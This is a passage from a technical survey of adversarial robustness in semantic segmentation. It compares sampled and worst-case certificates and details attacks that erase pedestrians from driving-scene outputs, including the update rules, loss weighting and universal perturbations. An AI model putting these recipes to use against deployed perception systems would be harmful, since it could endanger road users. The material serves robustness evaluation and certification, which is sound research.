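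A box around millions of logits is often much larger than it needs to be to contain the outputs. Hashemi and colleagues therefore compress the logits to a few main directions and take the convex hull of the first batch of outputs, which is the smallest convex set that contains them. A "clipping block" moves each new output to a nearby point in the hull, and conformal inference bounds only the remaining error. The final set is the hull enlarged by that bound. An earlier version, *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, used a small network trained to imitate the large one, which limited the perturbations the method could handle.

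| Dataset | Network parameters | Output size | Coverage | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (lungs) | 14.8 million | 512 × 512 | 0.999 | 5.6 min |
| OCTA-500 (retinal vessels) | 5.5 million | 304 × 304 | 0.999 | 9.8 min |
| CamVid (street scenes) | 12.5 million | 720 × 960 × 12 | 0.999 | 18.3 min |
| Cityscapes | 65.9 million | 256 × 512 × 19 | 0.99 | 3.5 min |

The confidence is 0.997 throughout, and the Cityscapes test uses the simpler box. The perturbations either cover the whole image or darken a random selection of bright pixels.

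To check the set computed for one CamVid image with 41,472 darkened pixels, Hashemi and colleagues drew another million random images. About three in a million outputs fell outside the set, far fewer than the permitted one in a thousand. Summed over all logits, the set was nearly twice as wide as the range these samples covered.

### A random image is not the worst image

Hashemi and colleagues compared the share of Cityscapes pixels that their method and the smoothing certificates left without a guarantee. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.17, their method left 0.064%, SegCertify left 7%, and SegCertify's hierarchical extension left 5%. At a radius of 0.82, the shares were 0.076%, 39% and 28%, respectively.

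These numbers measure different things. A smoothing certificate covers every image within the radius, while the sampled set covers at least 99% of images drawn uniformly from the same ball and so may miss an image that an attacker chooses deliberately.

The difference is very large because a full Cityscapes frame has about 6.3 million values. A random perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.17 spreads over all of them and typically changes each by about a sixtieth of a grey level. Saving the image in the usual 8-bit format would round these changes away.

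Consider a pixel where "person" leads by 0.3, and suppose this lead responds linearly to the image with a slope of 10 in the steepest direction. An attacker who follows that direction can flip the pixel with a perturbation of norm 0.03. A random perturbation of norm 0.17 points almost entirely in other directions. It changes the lead by only about

$$\frac{10\times0.17}{\sqrt{6.3\times10^6}} \approx 0.0007,$$

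so flipping the pixel would take an event about 440 standard deviations from the mean. Neither 8,000 samples nor a million would reveal the danger. The method would almost certainly mark the pixel as robust, and its guarantee about random images would be correct.

The share of uncertain pixels barely grows when the radius rises almost fivefold, probably because random perturbations stay almost harmless at the larger radius. Darkening has a similar problem, since independent random changes to thousands of pixels partly cancel, while an attacker can coordinate them.

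| Method | Model covered | Covers the worst image in the set? | Role of probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | Specially built network | Yes | None |
| Star-set reachability | Original network | Yes | None |
| SegCertify | Smoothed model | Yes | A certificate may be false because of an unlucky sample |
| Conformal reachability | Original network | No | Some images may escape, and the sample may be unlucky |

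Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee differs from those of smoothing and assumes a uniform distribution. They suggest replacing conformal inference with a robust version that also covers other distributions, but that version protects only against distributions close to the sampled one. An attacker who always submits the same carefully chosen image produces a distribution as far from uniform as possible. Higher coverage doesn't solve the problem either, because the attack can be among the images that remain uncovered.

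The sampled set thus supports a limited claim about class erasure. If "person" is the only class the set allows at some pixel, random perturbations of the tested kind will rarely erase the pedestrian. On Cityscapes, an average of 0.064% of the output pixels are uncertain, or about 84 pixels, while a pedestrian of 50 by 100 pixels in the full frame covers about 312 output pixels. In an image with 84 uncertain pixels, more than two thirds of such a pedestrian would keep its class under at least 99% of random perturbations, even if all of the uncertain pixels fell on the pedestrian. This guarantee could be useful against sensor noise that resembles the samples, but it gives no lower bound on the erasure radius.

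### What NNV3 adds

NNV already supported segmentation before its third version. NNV3 adds the conformal method as a second mode alongside star-set reachability. Tumlin and colleagues list lung segmentation in X-rays among its applications, but take those results from the earlier work. In their new test of the conformal mode, NNV3 verified three properties of an object detector in 111 to 132 seconds each, with a coverage and confidence of 0.999. NNV3 can also analyse three-dimensional convolutions, which matter for medical scans, though the test of that feature used a video classifier. It doesn't yet support attention, so its deterministic mode can't handle transformers.

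Both modes produce a star set that the same routine checks, so the word "verified" has two meanings. Tumlin and colleagues state that the conformal set is not an over-approximation and may omit some outputs, so a positive verdict holds only with the stated coverage and confidence. The tool's online tutorial, NNV's *Semantic Segmentation*, recommends the conformal mode for large networks and repeats the comparison with smoothing on Cityscapes, but does not warn that the guarantees differ. A user trying to rule out an attack that erases pedestrians could easily choose the method with the fewest uncertain pixels and get no protection against that attack.

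## Experiments that remove a class by a targeted attack

Random perturbations almost never make a class disappear, but an attacker who knows the network's weights can compute one that does. Since 2017, most researchers who have tried this have used much the same method. They specify the mask they want the network to output, with the class missing, and adjust the image step by step until the output resembles that mask.

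### Building the target mask

Fischer and colleagues introduced the usual target. Every pixel outside $S_c$ keeps its predicted class, and every pixel inside $S_c$ takes the class of the nearest pixel outside it. If $\nu(\omega)$ is that nearest pixel, the target is

$$y^*_\omega = \begin{cases} \hat y_\omega(x) & \text{if } \omega \notin S_c,\\ \hat y_{\nu(\omega)}(x) & \text{if } \omega \in S_c. \end{cases}$$

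When a pedestrian stands in front of a building, the attacked model might label the area around the feet "sidewalk" and the area around the head "building". The output looks like the same street without the pedestrian, so someone watching it has little reason to be suspicious.

In *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues (2021) call this the "dynamic nearest neighbor method" because the target changes with the scene. It therefore suits attacks on a moving car, where a fixed target mask would soon stop matching the street.

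### Moving the image towards the target

The attacker then needs a measure of how far the output is from the target. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. If $p_\omega$ is the probability that the network gives the target class at pixel $\omega$, the loss there is $-\ln p_\omega$, and $J$ is its average over the image. The gradient of $J$ tells the attacker, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss. Starting from $\delta = 0$, the attacker repeats

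$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{Clip}_\varepsilon\bigl\{\delta - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x J(x+\delta)\bigr\}.$$

Each step uses only the sign of the gradient, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount $\alpha$, here one grey level. Clipping then limits the total change in each value to the ℓ∞ budget $\varepsilon$, in either direction. Fischer and colleagues took about 12 such steps with $\varepsilon = 10$ grey levels.

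They scored the result with two percentages. The hidden share is the erased share $e_c$, and the preserved share is the percentage of pixels outside $S_c$ that keep their original class. A person pixel counts as hidden even if its new class differs from the one in the target mask.

### Hiding people from an early network

Fischer and colleagues attacked FCN-8s, an early convolutional segmentation network, on Cityscapes validation images shrunk to 1,024 by 512 pixels. At an $\varepsilon$ of about 10 grey levels, the attack hid over 85% of the person pixels on average and preserved over 97% of the background.

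An average of 85% means that at least 70% of the images lost half or more of their person pixels. It doesn't mean that any image lost 90%, since every image could have lost exactly 85%. A high preserved share can also leave many background pixels changed, because 3% of the background is more than 15,000 pixels, while a pedestrian of 50 by 100 pixels in the full-size frame covers only 1,250 pixels at this resolution.

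In a second test, Fischer and colleagues kept the finished perturbations only on the person pixels. In their example at $\varepsilon = 10$, most of these pixels still lost their class. This matters for comparisons with ℓ2 certificates because perturbing fewer pixels reduces the ℓ2 norm. Changing every value in the image by 10 grey levels gives a norm of about 49 on the unit scale, but changing only the 1,250 pixels of one pedestrian gives about 2.4. The perturbations were computed for the whole image, so an attack optimised for the person pixels from the start might do better still.

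### One perturbation for every image

The attack above needs a new computation for every image, which is difficult on live video. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues computed a single perturbation that also removes pedestrians from images not used to compute it (*Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, 2017). An attacker can prepare it in advance and add it to each frame without running the network.

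The method is the same except that it averages the gradient over 1,700 Cityscapes training images with pedestrians. A perturbation that can change every colour value in the image independently may fit the training images too closely and fail on new ones. To limit this, Metzen and colleagues optimised a tile of 512 by 512 pixels and repeated it across the image. Smaller tiles hid more pedestrian pixels in new images but disturbed the background more.

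The network was again FCN-8s, at the same image size.

| $\varepsilon$ (ℓ∞, grey levels) | Person pixels hidden, training images | Person pixels hidden, validation images | Background preserved, validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 34% | 94% |
| 5 | 93% | 81% | 85% |
| 10 | 100% | 92% | 86% |
| 20 | 100% | 93% | 87% |

At $\varepsilon = 10$, the perturbation hides every person pixel in the training images, so the 8% that the model still detects in the validation images are mostly due to a failure to generalise. Doubling the budget barely reduces that share. At $\varepsilon = 2$, the perturbation hides only 40% of person pixels even in the training images, but a perturbation computed separately for each image might hide more with the same budget.

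The output is also less convincing than in the single-image attack. At $\varepsilon = 10$, about 14% of the background changes class, and Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that a person looking closely would probably become suspicious. When they computed a separate perturbation for each image at the same budget, they achieved both goals almost perfectly. This suggests that a perturbation of 10 grey levels can achieve more than the earlier figure of 85%, although Fischer and colleagues had attacked a different trained copy of FCN-8s.

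The universal perturbation also worked on CamVid, another set of street images, where it hid 84.5% of the pedestrian pixels and preserved 79.6% of the background. Metzen and colleagues did not test whether it removes pedestrians from the output of a different network. They did test a different perturbation on a second network, one that makes FCN-8s output the same street scene whatever the input. On PSPNet, a newer network, it reduced the IoU with the true labels from 75.8% to 8.8%, but the output did not resemble the chosen scene.

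### Why pixels compete

To remove a class from a segmentation, an attacker must find a single perturbation that changes thousands of pixel predictions and leaves hundreds of thousands of others unchanged, whereas fooling an image classifier requires changing only one prediction. Neighbouring predictions depend on overlapping parts of the image, so a change that pushes one pixel towards its target class may push the next pixel away from its target.

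The cross-entropy loss makes this worse because it never reaches zero. A road pixel that the network already labels correctly with 90% confidence still contributes a gradient that would raise its confidence further, and this may oppose the gradient needed to hide a pedestrian. Metzen and colleagues therefore set the loss to zero for pixels where the network's confidence in the target class is above 75%.

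They also weighted the loss, where $\omega$ is now the weight on pixels of the class to be hidden and $1-\omega$ is the weight on all others. The second column of the table below shows the calculated effect of this weighting for an image with a single 1,250-pixel pedestrian, before any pixels drop out of the loss because their predictions are confident enough. The other columns show measured results for the universal perturbation at $\varepsilon = 10$.

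| Weight $\omega$ | Share of total weight on one pedestrian | Person pixels hidden | Background preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.24% | 41% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 2.1% | 70% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 19% | 83% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 70% | 88% | 89% |
| 0.9999 | 96% | 92% | 86% |

Without the weights, the attack focuses almost entirely on the background and leaves most of the pedestrians visible. Someone who ran only that version could conclude that the network resists class erasure at 10 grey levels, even though changing one number in the loss more than doubles the share of pedestrians hidden.

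*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) gives two further reasons why some pixels are hard to change. Attacking pixels that the network classifies with a confidence of 1 has very little effect, and the network uses surrounding context to correct isolated errors. The attack in this paper has no target mask, but it also works better when the optimisation concentrates on foreground objects instead of the whole image.

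### Removing, inserting and moving people

Chen, Wang and Crandall (2021), in *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, trained a generator network to produce the perturbation. The generator outputs a perturbation for each image in one pass, so the attack adapts to the image without repeating the gradient steps. The budget was again 10 in the ℓ∞ norm, and the classes to remove were "person" and "rider".

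Chen and colleagues replaced the nearest-neighbour rule with a simpler one, in which each target pixel takes its second most likely class. This also requires the smallest change in logits, whereas the nearest class in the image may have a much lower logit. The disadvantage is that the second most likely class for a pedestrian may be "rider", and they don't explain how they handle that case.

Against FCN-8s, a small generator changed 75% of the target pixels on Cityscapes and preserved 91% of the others. On two other driving datasets, BDD100K and Mapillary, it changed 67% and 68% of the target pixels and preserved 97% and 96% of the others. A much larger generator, about twice the size of the network under attack, changed 96% of the target pixels on Cityscapes. The network and the budget were the same, so the small generator's limitations explain most of the 25% of target pixels it failed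 to change.

Chen and colleagues also inserted people where there were none and moved people to other places. Insertion was easier than removal on all three datasets, and on Cityscapes 91% of the chosen pixels became "person". Relocation, which combines removal and insertion, was the hardest, at 68%. If the attack moves every person, all the real people are erased, but a safety check that only tests whether "person" appears somewhere in the mask would not detect this.

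For DeepLabV3+, a newer network, the only reported removal result is an overall success rate between 84% and 90%. It is unclear how this figure combines changed and preserved pixels, so it can't be read as the share of people hidden.

### Networks built for driving

Bär and colleagues used the nearest-neighbour target against ICNet, a network fast enough for live video. They chose it partly because it processes an image at several scales, and earlier work had found that such networks are often more robust. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the attack removed the pedestrians from one Cityscapes image and the cars from another, and the rest of the mask looked unchanged. Two images are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that the method is not limited to FCN-8s or to people.

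Bär and colleagues then tried to undo the attack by cleaning the image before segmentation. One technique replaces every small patch with the most similar patch from a library of a million clean ones, and another averages each pixel with others that have similar surroundings. Together they restored much of the original mask. However, the attacker in this test did not know about the cleaning. Bär and colleagues point out that other researchers have broken defences of this kind by approximating their gradients, and call for certification.

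In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024) attacked three convolutional networks and two transformers, SETR and SegFormer. All five had a mean IoU between 77% and 82% on clean Cityscapes images. One attack used the nearest-neighbour target to delete "person". Two others, built on a different algorithm, tried to make the networks label all pedestrians or all cars as street.

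The only measure of attack strength is the share of all pixels that end up wrong, which, like pixel accuracy, barely changes when a single pedestrian disappears. Maag and colleagues found that the transformers were often more robust across the full range of attacks, but it remains unknown whether they are better at keeping pedestrians in the mask.

Maag and colleagues mainly studied how to detect attacks. Networks tend to be less certain where an attack has succeeded, and a detector can look for this uncertainty. For class deletion on DeepLabv3+, the detectors achieved an area under the ROC curve between 80 and 100, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. They did poorly against one untargeted attack that produced wrong but confident predictions over large areas. Maag and colleagues assume that the detector stays secret, but an attacker who knew about it could also aim for confident predictions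 in the removed region.

Other recent work assumes attackers with different capabilities. *SegPAR* (Song, 2026) attacks one class at a time by querying the network and using only its outputs, while *SwitchPatch* (2025) uses physical patches. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) plants a backdoor in the segmentation model that can make it label a vehicle as road.

### Suppressing a concept that the user asks for

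SAM3, the latest model in the Segment Anything series, has no fixed list of classes. The user types a phrase such as "yellow bus", and the model either returns a mask for every matching object or reports that there are none. Class erasure here means that the model reports none when the object is in plain view.

The design includes a single number that affects every mask. For a given phrase, SAM3 estimates the probability that the concept is present at all, and multiplies the score of each candidate object by it:

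$$\text{final score} = \text{candidate score} \times \text{presence probability}.$$

If the presence probability falls to 0.01, no candidate can score above 0.01, however good its mask, so the model returns nothing at a cut-off of 0.5.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, attack this mechanism. They optimise one perturbation, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255, to push both the presence probability and the candidate scores towards 1%. To make the perturbation work for many phrasings, they have a language model write variants of each prompt and optimise against the variant that SAM3 recognises most strongly. The table gives the mean IoU for text prompts on the SA-CO dataset.

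| Model | Video, clean | Video, attacked | Images, clean | Images, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM3 | 68.48% | 0.00% | 87.54% | 0.07% |
| SAM3.1 | 68.73% | 1.32% | 72.65% | 0.61% |
| EfficientSAM3 | 73.52% | 12.50% | 75.06% | 11.19% |

The attack therefore suppresses the prompted concept, and on SAM3 it does so almost completely. The mean IoU there is 0.07%, so at most about one image in 700 can have kept an IoU above 50%.

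The perturbation from Zhou and colleagues suppresses whatever concept the user asks for rather than one chosen concept, and they have no equivalent of the preserved share. An attacker who wanted SAM3 to miss pedestrians but still find cars would need a different objective, and these results don't show how well it would work. A certificate against class erasure would have to rule out both kinds of attack.

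Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, also use one perturbation for all images and prompts, with a budget of 8/255. Averaged over five datasets, it lowers SAM3's mask average precision, a score for finding and outlining objects, from 59.43 to 18.73. Missed objects and misplaced masks both contribute to this drop, because the attack is designed to cause both. Attacking the presence probability alone lowered the score only to 57.34, so that probability is less of a weak point than the formula suggests.

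### What the budgets mean

These experiments show that changes of about 10 grey levels or less can erase a class from the output of ordinary, undefended networks. Each experiment fixes a perturbation budget and counts how many pixels change label, so the upper bound it gives on the erasure radius may be loose. Minimum-norm attacks give tighter bounds because they search for the smallest successful perturbation.

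With the usual target mask, the attacker must also preserve the background. The "vanishing attack" that Massena and colleagues bound does not have this requirement, so it may need a much smaller budget.

The two SAM3 papers also illustrate why a failed attack does not guarantee robustness. Both test UAP-SAM2, an older attack designed for SAM3's predecessor. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, it lowers average precision only from 59.43 to 56.82. Zhou and colleagues report that it reduces the mean IoU for text prompts on video from 68.48% to 1.18%. The measures and test images differ, and Zhou and colleagues allow perturbations of up to 10/255, compared with 8/255 for Wang and colleagues. They also optimise much longer, with 15 passes over 100 videos of 15 frames each, while Wang and colleagues make one pass over 100 images with two updates per image.

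## Strong attacks as a test of the worst-case bound

For a given network, a certificate gives a lower bound on the erasure radius and a successful attack gives an upper bound. The gap between them is the remaining uncertainty about the radius. Most attacks that remove a class also restrict what may replace it, which is harder than the erasure a certificate rules out. Many attacks are also poor at finding small perturbations. Both problems raise the upper bound and make the network look more robust than it is.

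### Four budgets in order

Fix one network, one image, one norm, a class $c$ and a share $\gamma$ of its pixels. Then

$$B \;\le\; R_{c,\gamma} \;\le\; T \;\le\; A .$$

Here $B$ is the certified bound and $R_{c,\gamma}$ is the true erasure radius. $T$ is the smallest budget that allows a targeted removal attack to succeed, and $A$ is the norm of a perturbation that such an attack has found.

The first inequality holds because the certificate guarantees that every perturbation that erases the share $\gamma$ has a norm of at least $B$. The infimum of these norms, $R_{c,\gamma}$, is therefore also at least $B$.

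For the second inequality, let $E$ be the set of perturbations that erase at least the share $\gamma$, and let $D$ be the set of those that succeed as targeted removal. A perturbation in $D$ has to erase the share $\gamma$, give the lost pixels their prescribed classes and leave the background as it was. Every member of $D$ therefore belongs to $E$, and an infimum over a smaller set cannot be lower:

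$$R_{c,\gamma} = \inf_{\delta\in E}\|\delta\| \;\le\; \inf_{\delta\in D}\|\delta\| = T .$$

The third inequality holds because the perturbation that the attack found is itself a member of $D$.

$T$ can exceed the erasure radius by any amount. If no image makes the network output the prescribed mask, $T$ is infinite, even if a small perturbation would make the network label the pedestrian as something else.

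The second step fails if an attack can count as successful while the model still predicts the class. Suppose a targeted attack succeeds once 99% of all pixels match a mask that omits one 5,000-pixel pedestrian. The pedestrian covers 0.24% of a full Cityscapes frame, so the prediction for the unperturbed image matches 99.76% of the mask, and a perturbation of zero would count as a success. The rule has to require the share $\gamma$ separately on the pixels of $S_c$.

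The certificate and the attack must also use the same network and norm. A certificate for a Lipschitz network and an attack on FCN-8s bound different quantities. One can use an ℓ∞ attack in an ℓ2 comparison by computing the ℓ2 norm of its perturbation, but the resulting bound is usually loose because such attacks tend to change most values in the image.

If an attack succeeds with a perturbation of norm below $B$, the certificate is false. Running a strong attack therefore also tests the program that computes the certificate.

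### What the extra demands cost in the Lipschitz bound

The Lipschitz certificate is based on the smallest change to the logits that erases the class. This change affects only the logits at the pixels of $S_c$ that it flips, so all other predictions stay the same. Requiring the background to be preserved therefore does not change the bound.

In a real network, erasing a class while leaving the rest of the segmentation unchanged is harder than erasing it alone, because a single image has to produce both effects. Metzen and colleagues, for example, hid more of the pedestrians only by preserving less of the background. The certificate ignores this conflict, so its bound is looser for stealthy removal than for plain erasure.

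A prescribed replacement does raise the bound, because the gap $G_\omega$ between the logit of $c$ and that of the prescribed class takes the place of the margin. For complete erasure in ℓ2,

$$T \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sqrt2\,L}\Bigl(\sum_{\omega\in S_c} G_\omega^2\Bigr)^{1/2}.$$

This equals the bound on the erasure radius only if the prescribed class is the runner-up at every pixel, as in the target Chen and colleagues used.

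The gap is only a lower bound on the cost if a third class lies in between. Take the pixel on the pedestrian's coat, with logits of 4.1 for "person", 3.8 for "building" and 1.1 for "road". Lowering "person" and raising "road" by 1.5 each brings both to 2.6, at a cost of 2.12, but "building" then wins. The cheapest way to make "road" at least tie for first place moves all three logits to 3.0, which costs

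$$\sqrt{1.1^2+0.8^2+1.9^2} \approx 2.34 .$$

Turning the pixel into "building" requires a change of 0.212. For a pedestrian of 5,000 such pixels and $L = 1$, the Lipschitz bound is about 15 for erasure and 165 for replacement by road. Testing only whether the pedestrian can become road could therefore overstate the protection against erasure by a factor of eleven.

### Searching for the erasure radius itself

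An attack that aims at the erasure radius drops both demands and solves

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad\text{such that}\quad \max_{k\ne c} f^k(x+\delta)_\omega > f^c(x+\delta)_\omega$$

for at least $\lceil\gamma|S_c|\rceil$ pixels of $S_c$, with $x+\delta$ still a valid image. The background does not appear in the problem, any class may replace $c$, and the budget is the quantity to minimise instead of a fixed limit.

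The simplest approach is to run an ordinary fixed-budget attack, with a loss that covers only the pixels of $S_c$, and find the smallest successful budget by binary search. Rony and colleagues adapted several older attacks in this way, although with a loss over the whole image. Thirteen halvings determine the ℓ∞ budget to within about 0.03 grey levels. The result is still only as good as the underlying attack, because one failure at a budget that is large enough sends the search towards larger budgets.

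Their own method, ALMA prox, minimises the norm directly. It replaces the condition "pixel $\omega$ no longer has class $y$" with a smooth one. If $z$ are the logits at the pixel and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest of them, the attack tries to make

$$d_\omega = \frac{z_y - \max_{k\ne y} z_k}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

negative. On the pedestrian's coat, this is $0.3/3.0 = 0.1$. The division makes the value independent of the scale of the logits.

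Each pixel has its own penalty multiplier, which grows while the pixel keeps its class and shrinks once it changes. This focuses the attack on the pixels that have not yet changed, without the hand-tuned weights that Metzen and colleagues needed. Some pixels may never change, and their multipliers would grow until they distorted the whole perturbation. ALMA prox therefore gradually drops the pixels that are hardest to change, up to the 1% that its success threshold allows it to miss.

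Minimising the ℓ∞ norm is awkward because its gradient involves only the largest entry of the perturbation. After each gradient step on the penalties, ALMA prox applies a proximal step, which replaces $\delta$ with the solution of

$$\min_p \;\tfrac12\|p-\delta\|_2^2 + \lambda\|p\|_\infty ,$$

subject to the permitted pixel range. The solution clips every entry to some level $\beta$, which a short search finds. For example, if the entries are 5, 3 and 1 and $\lambda = 4$, the best level is 2 and the result is 2, 2 and 1. Only the large entries shrink, so the attack lowers the maximum without discarding the rest of its progress.

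ALMA prox needs few changes to search for an erasure radius. It already uses a binary mask to skip unlabelled pixels, and this mask can instead select the pixels of $S_c$. The reference label $y$ becomes $c$, and the 99% threshold becomes $\gamma$. The attack's success rate then equals the erased share $e_c$. A polyp model with two classes has no third logit, so $d_\omega$ would have to be the plain difference between the two logits. For a comparison with an ℓ2 certificate, the proximal step would have to use the ℓ2 norm. Apart from the limits on pixel values, this step would shorten the whole perturbation by a fixed length instead of clipping its largest values.

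Rony and colleagues considered erasing a class on Cityscapes but found it unclear which class to choose in general. They used a fixed, typical street layout as their target instead.

### How far weaker attacks miss

The table gives the median ℓ∞ norm, in grey levels, of the perturbation that each of four attacks needed to succeed on Cityscapes. A value of 255 means the attack failed on at least half of the images. PGD (projected gradient descent) takes signed gradient steps within a fixed budget. DAG adds up gradients from the pixels that are still classified correctly and stops when enough predictions have changed. PDPGD also uses a proximal step.

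| Attack | DeepLabV3+, all pixels wrong | SegFormer, all pixels wrong | DeepLabV3+, street target | SegFormer, street target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with cross-entropy | 255 | 255 | 3.49 | 1.87 |
| DAG | 6.30 | 8.83 | 11.34 | 9.82 |
| PDPGD | 1.06 | 1.39 | 14.51 | 19.26 |
| ALMA prox | 0.24 | 0.33 | 1.15 | 0.65 |

In the first two columns, ALMA prox succeeded with perturbations of a fraction of a grey level, and the binary search allowed PGD budgets hundreds of times larger, so robustness cannot explain PGD's failures there. PDPGD comes second when every pixel has to be wrong and last when the output has to match the street layout. An attack that performs well on one goal may be weak on another, so results for pixel accuracy do not show which method is best at erasing a class.

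The target on PASCAL VOC is closer to class erasure, because the attack tries to make the model label every pixel as background. It succeeds if at most 1% of the labelled pixels get any other prediction. A class that covered at least a tenth of those pixels therefore loses at least 90% of its area, though a bird smaller than 1% of the image could remain in the prediction. The median perturbation norm was 0.25 grey levels for DeepLabV3+ and 0.52 for a DeepLabV3 network trained with DDC-AT, a method for making models resist attacks.

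Rony and colleagues acknowledge that the attack does not round pixel values to 8 bits, and that rounding would remove the smallest changes. The norms are still upper bounds on the erasure radius when pixels can take any real value.

For DeepLabV3+ on PASCAL VOC, making every pixel wrong took a median perturbation of 0.32 grey levels, more than removing all objects did. This does not contradict the inequality between the erasure radius and $T$, because an all-background mask leaves the background pixels correct and so does not make every pixel wrong.

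### Defences that withstand only some attacks

DDC-AT is a form of adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. Half of the images in each training batch are attacked and half are ordinary. *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Halmosi and Jelasity, 2023) tested it alongside simpler versions that train on 50% or 100% attacked images. All networks used the PSPNet architecture on Cityscapes, and the ℓ∞ budget was 0.03, or 7.65 grey levels. The table gives the mean IoU in percent.

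| Training | No attack | PGD, 6 steps | PGD, 120 steps | CIRA+, 120 steps | Worst attack for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6 | 2.1 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| DDC-AT | 71.70 | 28.70 | 14.28 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 50% attacked images | 69.00 | 25.80 | 14.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 100% attacked images | 42.47 | 19.01 | 11.32 | 13.79 | 10.13 |

DDC-AT is the most robust of the four networks against six steps of PGD, but it is hardly better than ordinary training under the strongest attack. The network trained only on attacked images does worse than DDC-AT against PGD, but it is the only one in the table that keeps a mean IoU above 1% under the strongest attack.

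The CIRA+ attack exposes the difference. It raises the cross-entropy loss and also pushes the network's internal features towards a random direction. Halmosi and Jelasity conclude that the two networks trained on half-attacked batches obfuscate their gradients, meaning that the gradients at the output no longer lead an attack such as PGD to the damaging perturbations that still exist.

If the mean IoU of 0.53% is a plain average over the 19 classes, no class, including "person", kept an IoU above about 10%. False detections may account for some of the lost IoU, so the figure does not show how much of any class was erased.

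In the minimum-norm tests, ALMA prox failed to make 99% of pixels wrong on a significant share of images when the network had trained on half-attacked batches. The much cruder DAG was the most successful attack on those networks, although ALMA prox had easily beaten it on the DDC-AT network that Rony and colleagues tested, which had a different architecture. It is therefore unsafe to rely on a single attack, even one that won every earlier comparison.

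The usual remedy is an ensemble of attacks. Each successful attack gives a valid upper bound, so the smallest of these bounds is also valid. Halmosi and Jelasity take the smallest bound for each image, and for the most robust network in the table the result is lower than the score under any single attack. For class erasure, the ensemble would have to select the attack that removes the most of the class in each image, because selecting by pixel accuracy might favor an attack that changes the predicted labels of the road but not those of the pedestrian.

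### Steering the loss with TsallisPGD

Part of PGD's weakness comes from the cross-entropy loss. If $p$ is the probability that the network gives the true class at a pixel, the gradient of the loss with respect to that class's logit has magnitude $1-p$. A pixel that the attack has already flipped, with $p = 0.001$, therefore has a gradient about 100 times as large as a pixel that is still correctly classified with $p = 0.99$.

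Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, replace the loss with

$$\mathcal L_q(p) = \frac{1-p^{\,1-q}}{1-q},$$

which becomes ordinary cross-entropy as $q$ approaches 1. The new loss multiplies the gradient at each pixel by $p^{1-q}$. For $q = -2$ that factor is $p^3$, and the confident pixel now pulls about ten million times as hard as the lost one. The pull is strongest at

$$p^\star = \frac{1-q}{2-q},$$

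or 0.75 for $q = -2$ and 0.5 for $q = 0$.

No fixed $q$ worked best in every case, so TsallisPGD raises $q$ steadily from $-2$ to 1 during the attack. It focuses first on confident pixels and ends with ordinary cross-entropy. Matyasko and colleagues chose this schedule on separate validation images and ran every attack for 300 steps. The table shows some of their results as the percentage of pixel accuracy remaining, with ℓ∞ budgets in grey levels. Masked cross-entropy limits the influence of pixels that are already misclassified.

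| Network | Dataset | Budget | No attack | Cross-entropy | Masked cross-entropy | TsallisPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, ordinary | Cityscapes | 0.25 | 95.3 | 22.1 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| PSPNet, DDC-AT | Cityscapes | 1 | 94.9 | 16.2 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| UPerNet, robust | PASCAL VOC | 8 | 92.7 | 77.2 | 73.8 | 72.8 |
| UPerNet, robust | PASCAL VOC | 12 | 92.7 | 53.1 | 31.5 | 30.7 |
| Segmenter, robust | ADE20K | 12 | 69.1 | 19.8 | 9.8 | 9.1 |

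TsallisPGD achieved or tied for the lowest accuracy in 16 of 21 settings, and achieved the lowest mean IoU in 13. Its lead over the best older attacks is often below one percentage point, and masked cross-entropy beats it on DDC-AT at one grey level. Abandoning plain cross-entropy gives a larger gain than switching from those older attacks to TsallisPGD.

These results also show how badly PGD did in the earlier tests. On a PSPNet with DDC-AT, an attack using plain cross-entropy reduced the mean IoU to 6.4% with a budget of one grey level. In the tests by Halmosi and Jelasity, 120 steps of PGD left the mean IoU at 14.28% with more than seven times that budget. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so if the two networks are the same, much of the apparent robustness in the earlier tests came from a poor search. The two teams prepared the test images differently,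 but that is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

Ensembles remain useful even with the new loss. Matyasko and colleagues combined runs with several fixed values of $q$ using SEA, an evaluation suite by Croce, Singh and Hein that aggregates attacks. On the robust UPerNet at 12 grey levels, the best single value reduced accuracy to 31.5%, and the combination reduced it to 27.2%. The runs evidently succeed on different images, but combining them takes several times the computation.

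With perturbations of one grey level, TsallisPGD reduced the accuracy of the ordinary PSPNet on Cityscapes to 0.0% after rounding, so on average fewer than one pixel in 2,000 kept its correct class. In a full-size frame, that is at most about 1,050 pixels, or a fifth of a pedestrian measuring 50 by 100 pixels. An attack that makes every pixel wrong also erases every class. Results at weaker settings do not support this conclusion. On PASCAL VOC, where background makes up a large share of the pixels, an accuracy of 72.8% could by itself mean that nearly every object has been erased. The corresponding mean IoU of 39.0% rules that out, but it does not show which classes survived.

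### Certified radii as a guide for the attacker

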